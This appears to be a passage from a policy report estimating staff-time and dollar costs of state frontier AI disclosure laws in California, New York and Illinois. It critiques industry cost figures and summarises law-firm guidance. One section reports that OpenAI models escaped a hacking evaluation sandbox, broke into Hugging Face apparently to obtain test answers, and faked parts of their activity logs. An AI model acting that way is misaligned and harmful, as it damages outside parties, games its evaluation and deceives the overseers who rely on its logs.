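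The upper figures in Rinehart's ranges probably come from *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a longer analysis that Claude wrote. Its estimates of 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 in later years nearly match those figures. The match isn't conclusive, because the two may be based on different versions of the bill. The op-ed describes fines as a percentage of computing costs, while Claude's analysis lists fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million.

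Unlike the Commerce Department, Claude divided its estimate into tasks, so readers can check the arithmetic and see which tasks remained after the March 2026 amendments.

| Task under the original bill | First year (hours) | Each later year (hours) | Status under the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | 400–600 | 80–120 | Kept, as a framework |
| Documentation and records | 200–300 | 100–150 | Kept in part |
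| Publication and government filings | 150–200 | 60–80 | Kept, with different filings |
| Yearly independent audit | 300–400 | 200–280 | Dropped |
| Incident reports | 100–150 | 50–80 | Kept |
| Whistleblower program | 200–250 | 60–80 | Dropped |
| Legal and compliance support | 400–500 | 200–250 | Kept in part |
| Protocol before training begins | 150–200 | 50–75 | Dropped |
| Actual sum of the tasks | 1,900–2,600 | 800–1,115 | |
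| Total given in the analysis | 2,100–2,800 | 1,200–1,600 | |

The totals in Claude's analysis are too high. The first-year total is 200 hours more than the sum of its tasks. The total for later years is more than 40 percent too high, and Rinehart's upper figure of 1,600 hours appears to repeat that error. GAO found the same kind of mistake in official estimates, but agency estimates go through some form of review, while Claude's analysis carries a notice that its content is user-generated and unverified.

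The law has also changed since then. Governor Hochul wrote in her memorandum on signing the original bill that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The amendments that aligned it with California's law also replaced the test based on computing costs with the $500 million revenue threshold, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Removing the audit, the whistleblower program and the protocol before training from Claude's list leaves 1,250 to 1,750 hours in the first year and 490 to 680 in each later year. Those figures are too low in one respect, because they omit duties in the amended law such as registration, transparency reports for new models and quarterly summaries of internal risk.

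### How far to trust the simulated hours

Nobody has yet been able to check the models' estimates against actual hours, because the Commerce rule never took effect and New York's law doesn't apply until January 2027. Rinehart took the idea from research by Park and colleagues, who used interviews with 1,052 real people to simulate them with language models, then measured how well the simulations reproduced their attitudes and behaviour. Rinehart's compliance test didn't start from interviews with compliance officers, and he had no real answers to compare with the models' estimates.

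A fairer test would use a form whose burden surveys have already measured, such as an American tax return. A model might still do well only because its training data included the official estimate.

The results also depend on the prompt. A model told to play a compliance officer may list every task a careful officer might think of, while a prompt about a chief financial officer looking for savings could produce a shorter list. Estimates also vary by model, and the highest for the Commerce rule was four times the lowest. Agreement between models would be weak evidence that an estimate is accurate, because they are trained on much of the same public writing about compliance and could all repeat the same mistake.

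The biggest problem with using Claude's analysis to estimate incremental cost is that it ignores existing practice. It includes 400 to 600 hours for developing a safety protocol, though most of the leading developers had already published one by June 2025. It also ignores the work that a company would do to comply with California or EU law. It therefore estimates what the original New York bill would cost a frontier developer starting from nothing, though such a developer may not exist.

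Rinehart acknowledged some of this, calling the March estimates "heroic" and offering them as a gut check. The models in the test are also old. A current model would be much less likely to make arithmetic errors, but it would still need to be given the number of hours Google's lawyers spent on their last framework.

### Converting the hours to dollars

The cost in dollars depends almost as much on the wage as on the hours. The first two rates in the table below are California's blended wage and its wage for lawyers. The other two are hypothetical: $200 is the rate used in the earlier examples, and $500 represents staff who cost their employer about $1 million a year.

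| Estimate | Hours per company | At $56.40 | At $100.61 | At $200 | At $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule, 15 companies | 333 | $19,000 | $34,000 | $67,000 | $167,000 |
| Commerce rule, 5 companies | 1,000 | $56,000 | $101,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Commerce rule, ChatGPT | 280 | $16,000 | $28,000 | $56,000 | $140,000 |
| Commerce rule, Grok | 380 | $21,000 | $38,000 | $76,000 | $190,000 |
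| Commerce rule, Claude | 1,140 | $64,000 | $115,000 | $228,000 | $570,000 |
| Original RAISE bill, first year, Claude | 2,100–2,800 | $118,000–$158,000 | $211,000–$282,000 | $420,000–$560,000 | $1.05–$1.4 million |
| Original RAISE bill, later years, Claude | 1,200–1,600 | $68,000–$90,000 | $121,000–$161,000 | $240,000–$320,000 | $600,000–$800,000 |

The highest figure, $1.4 million, uses an inflated total and the highest wage for a company with no existing safety work. It is only 0.28 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Staff time alone is therefore unlikely to make these laws a heavy burden for large developers, even if the official and simulated estimates are several times too low.

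Claude's list also gives a rough idea of what New York's law adds for a developer that already complies with California's. Such a developer already has a framework, a way to publish it, record-keeping and an incident procedure. Removing those tasks reduces the 1,250 to 1,750 hours left after the amendments to the 400 to 500 for legal and compliance support. That would cost $40,000 to $50,000 at the lawyers' wage, or $200,000 to $250,000 at $500 an hour. Some of this support would overlap with work for California, while registration and the shorter incident deadline would add a little.

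The audit hours no longer apply to New York, but they are relevant to Illinois, whose audit is very similar to the one in the original New York bill. Claude estimated that the developer's own staff would spend 300 to 400 hours on the first audit, mostly choosing an auditor, preparing for the visit and redacting the report. Excluding the auditor's fee, this would cost $30,000 to $40,000 at the lawyers' wage, or $150,000 to $200,000 at $500 an hour.

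## Industry claims about the burden and where their numbers come from

The trade groups that opposed SB 53 gave California's legislators detailed objections to the bill but no estimate of what compliance would cost. The best-known figures in the wider debate, 17 percent of the cost of an AI system and $16,000 a year for a small business, come from studies of other laws. No industry survey or cost estimate specific to the three state laws appears to be public. Rinehart's estimate for New York's original bill comes closest, but the figures came from language models rather than companies.

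### Objections to SB 53 itself

In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups CCIA and TechNet said in a joint letter that they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. The California Legislature's analysis reprints much of the letter. The groups object to the bill's requirements, and most of their objections would apply even if no other state had a similar law.

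| Objection | What the groups wanted | What New York and Illinois add |
|---|---|---|
| A $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error | 60 days to correct violations; penalties only for material failures | Two more attorneys general who can sue |
| 15 days is too short to establish the facts of an incident | Time to investigate | A 72-hour deadline |
| Quarterly summaries of internal risk are unnecessary and could leak | Fewer summaries, "ironclad safeguards" | Two more offices that hold the summaries |
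| Developers must justify redactions | No duty to disclose trade secrets or security details | Almost nothing, because the rule is the same |
| Special whistleblower rules for one industry | Reliance on existing law | Near-identical rules in Illinois |
| The main duties depend on a company's size | Rules based on a model's risk | Nothing, because the threshold is the same |

The penalty objection becomes stronger with each new law. If a mistake in one transparency report broke all three state laws, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $3 million instead of $1 million. Actual penalties could be lower, though, and California's legislators had already cut their state's maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

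The objection to the deadline is weaker because the report is short enough for a company to file before finishing its investigation. The groups' main worry about the quarterly summaries was that hackers or foreign governments might obtain them. A leak could cost a developer far more than writing the summary, and nobody has estimated how likely a leak is.

Basing the rules on a model's risk could make compliance more expensive for the industry as a whole. The groups cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model, and argued that the bill was wrong to leave such companies out. Including them would give small companies duties that now apply only to large ones.

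The groups also asked California to state that a developer isn't responsible for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) criticizes the enacted law for omitting this. Lawyers therefore have to work out whether the developer is responsible in such cases, particularly for companies that let anyone download and alter their models.

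### Objections to having several laws

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues on constitutional grounds that some state AI bills put too heavy a burden on trade between states (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*). Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, even if Congress hasn't legislated on the subject.

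In the leading recent case, the Supreme Court in 2023 upheld a California law that banned the sale of meat from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the farmers it affected were in other states. A farmer could follow California's rule everywhere, keep a separate herd for California, or stop selling there. The Court held that compliance costs alone didn't make the law unconstitutional, at least where producers could pass some of them on to consumers.

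A company that publishes a safety framework can follow the strictest rule everywhere much more easily than a pig farmer can, because one web page can serve every state. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that small developers have fewer options, since they often have no general counsel and can't easily keep a product out of one state, especially if anyone can download the model. But they accept that such requirements might not be very significant for large companies with hundreds or thousands of lawyers. The frontier laws place their main duties on those large companies.

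Their essay discusses the RAISE Act as it stood before the governor signed and amended it. CCIA's comparison from October 2025 also covers that earlier version. CCIA objects that New York's bill required safeguards against unreasonable risk without defining adequate safeguards, and that its definition of severe harm started at 100 deaths or serious injuries, while California's started at more than 50 deaths.

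The March 2026 amendments brought New York into line with California on both points and cut its maximum fines by 90 percent. Of the differences CCIA listed that affect developers, only the shorter reporting deadline and the higher fine for repeat violations remain. The wording of the state laws has become more alike, but New York's registration and charges and the Illinois audit are new kinds of duty.

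In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order that criticised a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Richardson and Tanenblatt (2026), in *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, call the order a necessary first step. The order's reference to 50 regimes is a warning about where state AI legislation in general might lead, and only three states have frontier disclosure laws so far.

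Support for a single national standard extends well beyond opponents of SB 53. Anthropic, in its letter supporting the bill, also said that federal rules would be preferable to a patchwork. The Cato Institute's Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, wants a federal statute that overrides state laws, and cites experience with other digital technologies. CCIA renewed its case this month in an announcement by Jones (2026), *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, which warns that inconsistent definitions, obligations and enforcement standards can raise compliance costs. It mentions the Illinois audits but doesn't estimate the increase.

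### Where the 17 percent comes from

Richardson and Tanenblatt, who advise clients on regulatory risk at the law firm Dentons, cite "industry estimates" that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of an AI system, but they don't name the estimates. The figure almost certainly comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission ordered while drafting the AI Act.

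The researchers imagined an average AI system worth €170,000. They listed the tasks that five proposed requirements would create, estimated the minutes each task would take and priced the time at €32 an hour. They then added the cost of extra staff, data and security tests.

| Requirement | Yearly cost for one system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
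| Information for users and authorities | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about €29,300, or 17.22 percent of €170,000. It includes about 343 hours of administrative work, a fifth of a full-time post, and €5,000 of outside security testing.

This percentage depends on the assumed value of the system, because most of the tasks wouldn't take 100 times as long for a system that cost 100 times as much. Applying it to frontier models is therefore misleading. For a model with an $80 million training run, 17 percent would be $13.6 million, while the study's €29,277, or about $34,000 at the study's exchange rate, would be 0.04 percent. Neither figure is an estimate of the cost of a frontier disclosure law, since the five requirements were for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that assesses students.

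The 17 percent figure is also for a company that does none of the required work already. Renda and colleagues expected existing practice and experience to reduce costs by about 36 percent by 2025, which would bring the figure to 11 percent. They assumed the information technology industry could avoid half the cost, which would put its figure below 9 percent.

The 17 percent figure became widely known through the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* announced the center's report on the proposed law. CEPS, the think tank that had led the Commission's study, pointed out in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, which the study took to be 10 percent of the total, and applied in full only to companies that met none of the requirements. CEPS suspected that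 Mueller had multiplied the percentage by the highest forecast of total European AI spending.

The study's own tables support that suspicion. The high-end costs for 2021 to 2025, with every AI system included and no allowance for existing practice, add up to €31.3 billion. The total changes a great deal under the study's other assumptions:

| Assumptions, all with high growth in AI spending | Cost to the EU economy, 2021–2025 |
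|---|---|
| Every AI system, no existing practice | €31.3 billion |
| 10 percent of systems, no existing practice | €3.1 billion |
| 10 percent of systems, less existing practice | €2.4 billion |
| The same, plus certification | €4.4 billion |

Mueller also put the cost for a small or mid-sized company at up to €400,000. CEPS thought this figure probably combined the highest estimate for setting up a quality-management system, €330,000, with €71,400 for a year's maintenance. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended including the cost of that system, while Commission staff called its inclusion misleading because most AI companies already had such a system. This dispute over the baseline resembles the one over whether to count frameworks that developers had already written as a cost of SB 53.

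For a small company that did have to start from nothing, 17 percent could be too low. The study left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, and experts at one of its workshops said that €32 an hour was less than AI specialists earn. Certifying a single product would have added another 10 to 14 percent of its development cost. The figure was a reasonable first estimate for small, high-risk products, but it has little relevance to the companies that California, New York and Illinois regulate.

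### The figures for small businesses

Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, say that California's rules on algorithms, privacy and cybersecurity will cost each small business in the state "nearly $16,000" a year. Richardson and Tanenblatt repeat the number. Neither article gives a source, but the most likely one is the *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* that the California Privacy Protection Agency signed in August 2025. It puts the continuing cost for a small business at $16,377 a year for ten years. That is slightly more than $16,000, so the Chamber may have used another version of the statement.

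The rules apply to businesses that meet the revenue or other criteria in California's consumer privacy law. They require cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments, and they impose duties on companies that use automated systems to make significant decisions about people. None of them concerns frontier models. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California Privacy Protection Agency removed the term "artificial intelligence" from the part about training these automated systems.

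The agency expected the rules to cost 52,326 businesses a total of $4.8 billion over ten years, or about $9,200 a year each. The $16,377 figure may therefore describe a company that has to follow more of the rules than the average one does. In January 2026, Crenshaw (2026) used a lower figure, "exceeding $10,000" a year, for what seem to be the same rules.

Crenshaw and Richards also write that the expense could make a local coffee shop owner hesitate to use AI to expand into other states. The agency counted at most 27,659 small businesses covered by the rules, and few of them are likely to be coffee shops.

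But industry had a fair complaint about the official estimate. Commenting on an earlier draft, CalChamber (2024) objected that the hourly wages seemed to leave out expenses that add 30 percent or more, and that $150 an hour was too little for an outside cybersecurity audit. Raising pay rates by 30 percent would have added more than $1 billion to the state's total.

The privacy rules also let a business reuse a risk assessment that it wrote for another state's law, provided that it adds anything California's rules require that the other state's don't. The agency gives an example based on Colorado's rules. The frontier laws have no such provision, and adding one would make them cheaper to follow.

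Other numbers in the two articles have even less to do with frontier disclosure. Crenshaw and Richards applied the projected effects of Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law to the whole country and estimated a loss of up to 713,000 jobs, assuming a 1 percent fall in productivity. They also report that 65 percent of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state laws. That figure comes from an opinion survey about laws that affect businesses using AI, whereas a frontier law regulates the company that trained the model.

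Richardson and Tanenblatt describe a self-driving vehicle start-up, PerceptIn, that budgeted $10,000 for compliance and spent more than $344,000 on each project before the company closed. They don't say which rules caused the expense. They also cite Harvard Kennedy School research in which a 200 percent rise in fixed compliance costs turns a start-up's 13 percent profit margin into a 7 percent loss. If nothing else changed, the start-up must have been spending 10 percent of its revenue on compliance before the rise. A company with revenue at the $500 million threshold would have to spend $50 million a year on compliance to be in the same position. Richardson and Tanenblatt call the state patchwork "a manageable cost of doing business" for the biggest technology companies.

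### What the bill counts include

Perault and Ramaswamy counted more than 1,000 proposed state AI laws in 2025, Crenshaw and Richards more than 1,100, and Richardson and Tanenblatt more than 1,200, of which at least 145 passed. The totals probably differ mainly because they came out in September, November and January. They may also count some bills twice, because a bill such as New York's RAISE Act had one number in the state Senate and another in the Assembly.

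The 2025 sessions produced only two frontier disclosure laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If the count of 145 includes both, they make up 1.4 percent of it. None of the three articles gives the number of bills, among the 1,000 or more, that would have imposed similar duties. CCIA's 2026 report covers chatbots, children's online safety, watermarks and digital replicas of people as well as AI safety, which suggests what else such counts include.

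The bill counts have some relevance to frontier developers. OpenAI and Google run consumer chatbots, so they must also follow chatbot laws, and a federal statute that overrode all state AI laws would save them more than the cost of three disclosure laws. But those savings wouldn't show what New York's or Illinois's disclosure law costs, and the number of bills doesn't show how many hours of work any of them requires.

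### Arguments that don't depend on these numbers

More states may pass frontier laws, and they may not copy the existing ones. Jones reports that CCIA expects continued activity in 2027 and names Massachusetts among the most active states on AI safety rules. The invented figures from earlier examples give a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose the other 47 states all passed a law like New York's:

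- At 150 hours per law and $200 an hour, the extra work would cost a developer about $1.4 million.
- If lawyers also spent 20 hours reconciling every pair of laws, the number of pairs would rise from six to 1,275, which would add about $5.1 million.
- If each new state charged the developer $400,000 a year for its regulator, the charges would add $18.8 million.

The total is about $25 million, which would be trivial for Anthropic or Google but 5 percent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. Regulators' charges make up about three-quarters of the total. This is the strongest case for worrying about a patchwork of laws. It holds even if the laws are identical, and separate audits would strengthen it.

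The reply is that 50 such laws are unlikely any time soon, and that New York rewrote its act to match California's within months. Lawyers also wouldn't need 20 hours to compare two laws with the same wording. States could eliminate most of the remaining cost, without reducing disclosure, by accepting each other's filings and audits.

Cheaper computing will also bring more companies over the threshold of 10^26 operations. If the price of a training run fell by a hypothetical 30 percent a year, an $80 million run would cost about $19 million after four years. A large bank or retailer could afford that. The trade groups' letter quotes the governor's expert group, which warned that thresholds based on company size could cover "massive, established companies in other industries" that are only experimenting with AI. Such a company would have no framework to reuse, so its added work would be close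 to the full 1,600 hours in the first example rather than 800.

But cheaper computing doesn't push any company over the revenue threshold, and a company that exceeds only the computing threshold has light duties. A bank might also decide it's simpler to buy access to someone else's model. The legislatures could raise the computing threshold if it began to cover too many companies.

Frontier developers below $500 million in revenue still have those lighter duties, and Perault and Ramaswamy are right that they burden a small legal team more than a large one. But 100 hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour would cost $50,000, which is very little for a company that has paid tens of millions for a training run. Start-ups and open-source developers that never reach 10^26 operations have no duties under these laws. Compliance gets harder when a company passes $500 million in revenue and has to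 write its first framework and prepare for its first audit.

Developers may pass some of the cost to customers. In their European study, Renda and colleagues assumed that developers, the businesses that deploy AI and end users would eventually share compliance costs equally. If a developer with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue spent $2 million a year complying with these laws and recovered all of it through prices, a customer would pay about 3 cents more on a $1,000 bill. A developer with $500 million in revenue would have to add $4, and might not be able to if its larger competitors charged less.

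Contracts could affect customers more than prices do. A developer that has 72 hours to report an incident might require business customers to tell it about serious failures within a day, keep logs and answer its questions. The state laws don't impose these duties on customers, so the developer would be choosing to add them, but a hospital or factory would still need staff to meet them. Many customers already have to report security problems to their suppliers and might only need to add a step to an existing procedure.

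## What lawyers and developers report about the work

No law firm or developer appears to have published the hours, fees or staff that these laws require, but lawyers have published many task lists. They mostly agree that New York's law adds little for a developer that already complies with California's, and that the Illinois audit adds much more. A lot of their advice concerns legal exposure, which estimates of staff time don't include.

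### What lawyers tell developers to do

*California SB 53*, a guide by the law firm Nelson Mullins, advises a developer to form a working group of lawyers, researchers and security staff, and to compare its current practice with the statute. The group would then write templates for transparency reports and risk summaries, start an incident log, train staff to escalate problems and open an anonymous channel for concerns. Most of this is set-up work that a developer has little reason to repeat for a second state.

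Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* draws on interviews with lawyers at five firms in early 2026, while New York's amendments were still before the legislature. Michael Atleson of DLA Piper said that developers complying with California's law should be "most of the way there", and that New York's extra words "in detail" might not change a framework at all. Marian Waldmann Agarwal of Morrison Foerster was more worried about the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, because companies usually spend the first days in chaos, trying to work out what happened.

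Agarwal usually starts with a common baseline that meets 90 percent of a company's obligations under all the laws, then adds what each jurisdiction requires. If hours split the same way, the 1,000 shared hours in the first section's invented example would leave about 111 hours for the four regimes' separate requirements, or about 28 each instead of the example's 150. But Agarwal was counting obligations across many kinds of law, and the last 10 percent may take the most time per obligation. Some companies skip part of that 10 percent and accept the risk, so they may spend less than full compliance would cost.

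Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) recommends a single program for all three states, built around the strictest deadline. The firm considers the Illinois audit the most demanding requirement and advises developers to start looking for qualified evaluators now. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden suggest a trial audit before the first compulsory one. They call the state laws a patchwork, but they too advise developers to see how Illinois can fit into their existing compliance programs.

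The table combines this advice for a developer that already follows SB 53.

| Law added | Task | What the developer can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Shorten the incident procedure from 15 days to 72 hours | California's definitions and escalation steps |
| New York | File a disclosure statement and budget for the regulator's charge | Almost nothing |
| New York | Prepare for document requests from a financial regulator | Records kept for California |
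| New York | Revise contracts with customers and suppliers | Existing terms on incidents and liability |
| Illinois | Choose an auditor, agree on the scope and perhaps run a trial audit | The comparison of practice with California's statute |
| Illinois | File a second disclosure statement and pay a second charge | New York's statement |
| Illinois | Add two recipients to the incident procedure | New York's 72-hour procedure |

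In a January 2026 post on the website of the law firm Jones Walker, the firm's Jason Loring expects New York's Department of Financial Services to examine AI developers about as closely as it examines financial companies' cybersecurity. He expects detailed document requests and settlements that force changes to operations. Vivek Mohan of Gibson Dunn told Cybersecurity Law Report that the department would bring a "supervisory mindset". The document requests don't follow from the wording of New York's law, so if Loring and Mohan are right, New York's version of a duty could cost more than California's even where the two texts match. But these are predictions about an office that hasn't yet started enforcing the act.

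Law firms sell compliance work, so they have a reason to make new laws sound demanding. Their agreement that New York's law adds little is therefore more persuasive than their warnings. None of these guides includes the firm's fees or the number of people a developer would need for compliance. A trial audit could cost as much as a real one.

The guides also contain mistakes. In July 2026 Levi and colleagues still described New York's law as having a 100-person harm threshold and a test based on computing costs, both of which the March amendments had removed. Crowell & Moring presents the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger as the strict Illinois rule, although all three states have it. Nelson Mullins says California doesn't explicitly require a yearly review of the framework, but it does. Paying clients presumably get more careful advice, but if specialist firms confuse these laws in public,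 a developer can't rely on a junior lawyer to compare them in an afternoon.

### Why each sentence needs review

Nelson Mullins advises legal review of every public statement on model safety, including blog posts, press releases and investor materials, because a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework or misleading people about it. The firm also recommends keeping a record that links each statement to internal evidence. If a developer makes 200 such statements a year and each takes two hours to check, the review takes 400 hours, more than any single law adds in the invented example. But all three states prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so one review can cover all three, and companies were already checking what they told investors.

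The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the wording of OpenAI's framework, which required extra safeguards against a model that might deceive people or sabotage safety research. The Midas Project argued that the model's high cybersecurity risk was enough to trigger these safeguards. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that they applied only when that risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and said it had tried to clarify this in the safety report it released with the model.

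Suppose that on Monday, March 6, 2028, a developer approves a change to a sentence like that one in its framework. Under the EU Code, it must give the AI Office the new version and a log of the change by March 13. If the change is material, the three states require it to publish the revised framework and a justification by April 5. Agarwal thought this 30-day period could also be difficult for companies.

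The writing is the easy part. Lawyers also have to check whether system cards for models already on the market describe the old rule, and whether the company explained it differently in a confidential risk summary. If it did, the company may have to send corrections to three state offices. Someone also has to make sure the press office and investor relations team stop using the old wording. The hours below are invented.

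| Step | Hours for California and the EU | Added by New York | Added by Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the sentence and its justification | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Decide whether the change is material | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Compare it with system cards and confidential filings | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Compare it with press and investor statements | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Get approval from senior staff | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish it and send it to the AI Office | 2 | 0 | 0 |
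| Save evidence for the auditor | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 66 | 3 | 6 |

At $500 an hour, the change costs $33,000 for California and the EU, another $1,500 for New York and another $3,000 for Illinois. The developer would have spent some of the $33,000 anyway, since a company that changes a safety rule has to write down the change and get it approved. The extra hours for New York and Illinois would grow quickly if the company had worded its account differently for each regulator, which is a good reason to send them all the same text.

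The laws also let a company reduce its exposure by promising less. Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out to Cybersecurity Law Report that New York's definition covers only "foreseeable" and "material" risks, so a company can leave out those it plausibly considers neither. OpenAI's official framework already omits the promise to halt development that its voluntary policy contains. A short framework with few firm commitments is cheaper to review, follow and audit, so a developer's compliance costs may be low partly because it promised little.

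### The first year under SB 53

Outsiders can read the frameworks and transparency reports that developers have published since January 2026, but they can't see most of the other work. Developers file incident reports and risk summaries confidentially, through the portal on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Nobody has published a count of these filings. Cal OES is due to begin publishing anonymized yearly summaries of incidents by January 1, 2027, according to a July 2026 guide in the National Law Review, but those won't cover the hours that companies spent on compliance.

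At a hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The law has no routine compliance check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A developer could therefore have spent very little to follow its own framework in 2026 without anyone outside the company noticing.

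The quarterly summaries may also cost little to prepare. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that they could become an administrative formality, because developers have to file them even when nothing has changed. Once a developer has a template, a filing that reports no change might take an hour.

The hearing followed a well-known incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. A deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

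KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this to the law's high threshold for harm and to an exclusion for the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only deception in a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Mission Local reports that METR investigators found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so a lawyer could have argued that this deception fell outside the exclusion. The state would still have needed evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

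Deciding that an incident isn't reportable can therefore take more legal work than filling in the report. One analysis could serve all three states, but from January 2027 lawyers will have three days to complete it instead of 15. The EU Code's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the Hugging Face attack more closely, so a signatory would need a separate analysis for Europe.

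California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California laws. The office sued OpenAI in mid-November. Its announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that the company knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

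The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. No penalty under SB 53 appears to be public. The state could probably have brought much of the same case without SB 53, so most of OpenAI's defence costs belong in the baseline.

Those costs could still be far larger than any cost in the task lists. The complaint names eight of the state's lawyers besides Attorney General Rob Bonta. If OpenAI used eight lawyers for 1,000 hours each at $500 an hour, it would spend $4 million, nearly three times the highest estimate of the cost of staff time for New York's original bill.

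The state also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. A developer can therefore be sued over statements that no frontier law required. That weakens one argument for counting legal exposure as a large cost of SB 53, because voluntary promises already carried legal risk. SB 53 adds a penalty for a developer that breaks its framework, even if the state can't prove that the developer misled anyone.

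Pennsylvania, which has no frontier disclosure law, joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI about the same incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The company's lawyers have to keep those answers consistent with what it tells California, federal authorities and the court. Each new reporting law adds another account to check, but a serious incident would lead to several accounts anyway.

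California may soon change its requirements for developers. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for mandatory safety standards, wider incident reporting, independent testing and emergency shutdown procedures. Newsom has signed separate laws on independent AI verifiers and a state registry of AI auditors.

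If California required a yearly audit and accepted the one done for Illinois, the incremental cost of the Illinois audit would fall to almost nothing, because developers would need an audit even if Illinois repealed its law. If each state required its own audit, developers might pay for two. The new standards would probably cost developers far more than sharing an audit would save, since testing models throughout training takes much more work than describing the tests.

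### What developers say about the cost

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Crowell & Moring. It also said that the three states' laws were beginning to create a national framework in practice. OpenAI hadn't previously committed to outside audits of whether it followed its own framework, so the bill would give it a new expense.

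That suggests OpenAI considered the expense tolerable, but it doesn't show how large it was. The company also had other reasons to support the bill. A third law similar to the first two makes a more demanding one elsewhere less likely, and a reputation for supporting regulation helps a company that is under investigation or hoping for favourable federal rules. In 2024 OpenAI's leaders opposed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which also required yearly outside audits. Since the Hugging Face attack they have called for a stronger SB 53, Mission Local reports. Audits didn't obviously become much cheaper in those two years, so politics probably explains more of the change than cost does.

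Developers that object to disclosure rules tend to complain about legal risk and trade secrets. Meta refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized other parts, including those on copyright, and neither company gave a figure for the cost of compliance.

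In December 2025 xAI also sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Losing a valuable secret could cost a developer far more than writing the disclosure. This argument applies less to SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets.

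Securities filings might seem a better source, because a company can get into serious trouble for misleading investors. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing contains 93 pages of risk warnings (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). One is that the company's position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Another is that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

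These warnings describe what might happen and don't estimate costs. An estimate would name a law or a type of work and give the amount the company had spent or expected to spend. The sentence about regulatory action would read the same whether Anthropic spent $200,000 or $20 million a year on these laws. Companies include as many risk warnings as they can because a shareholder who was warned has a weaker case if the share price falls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate.

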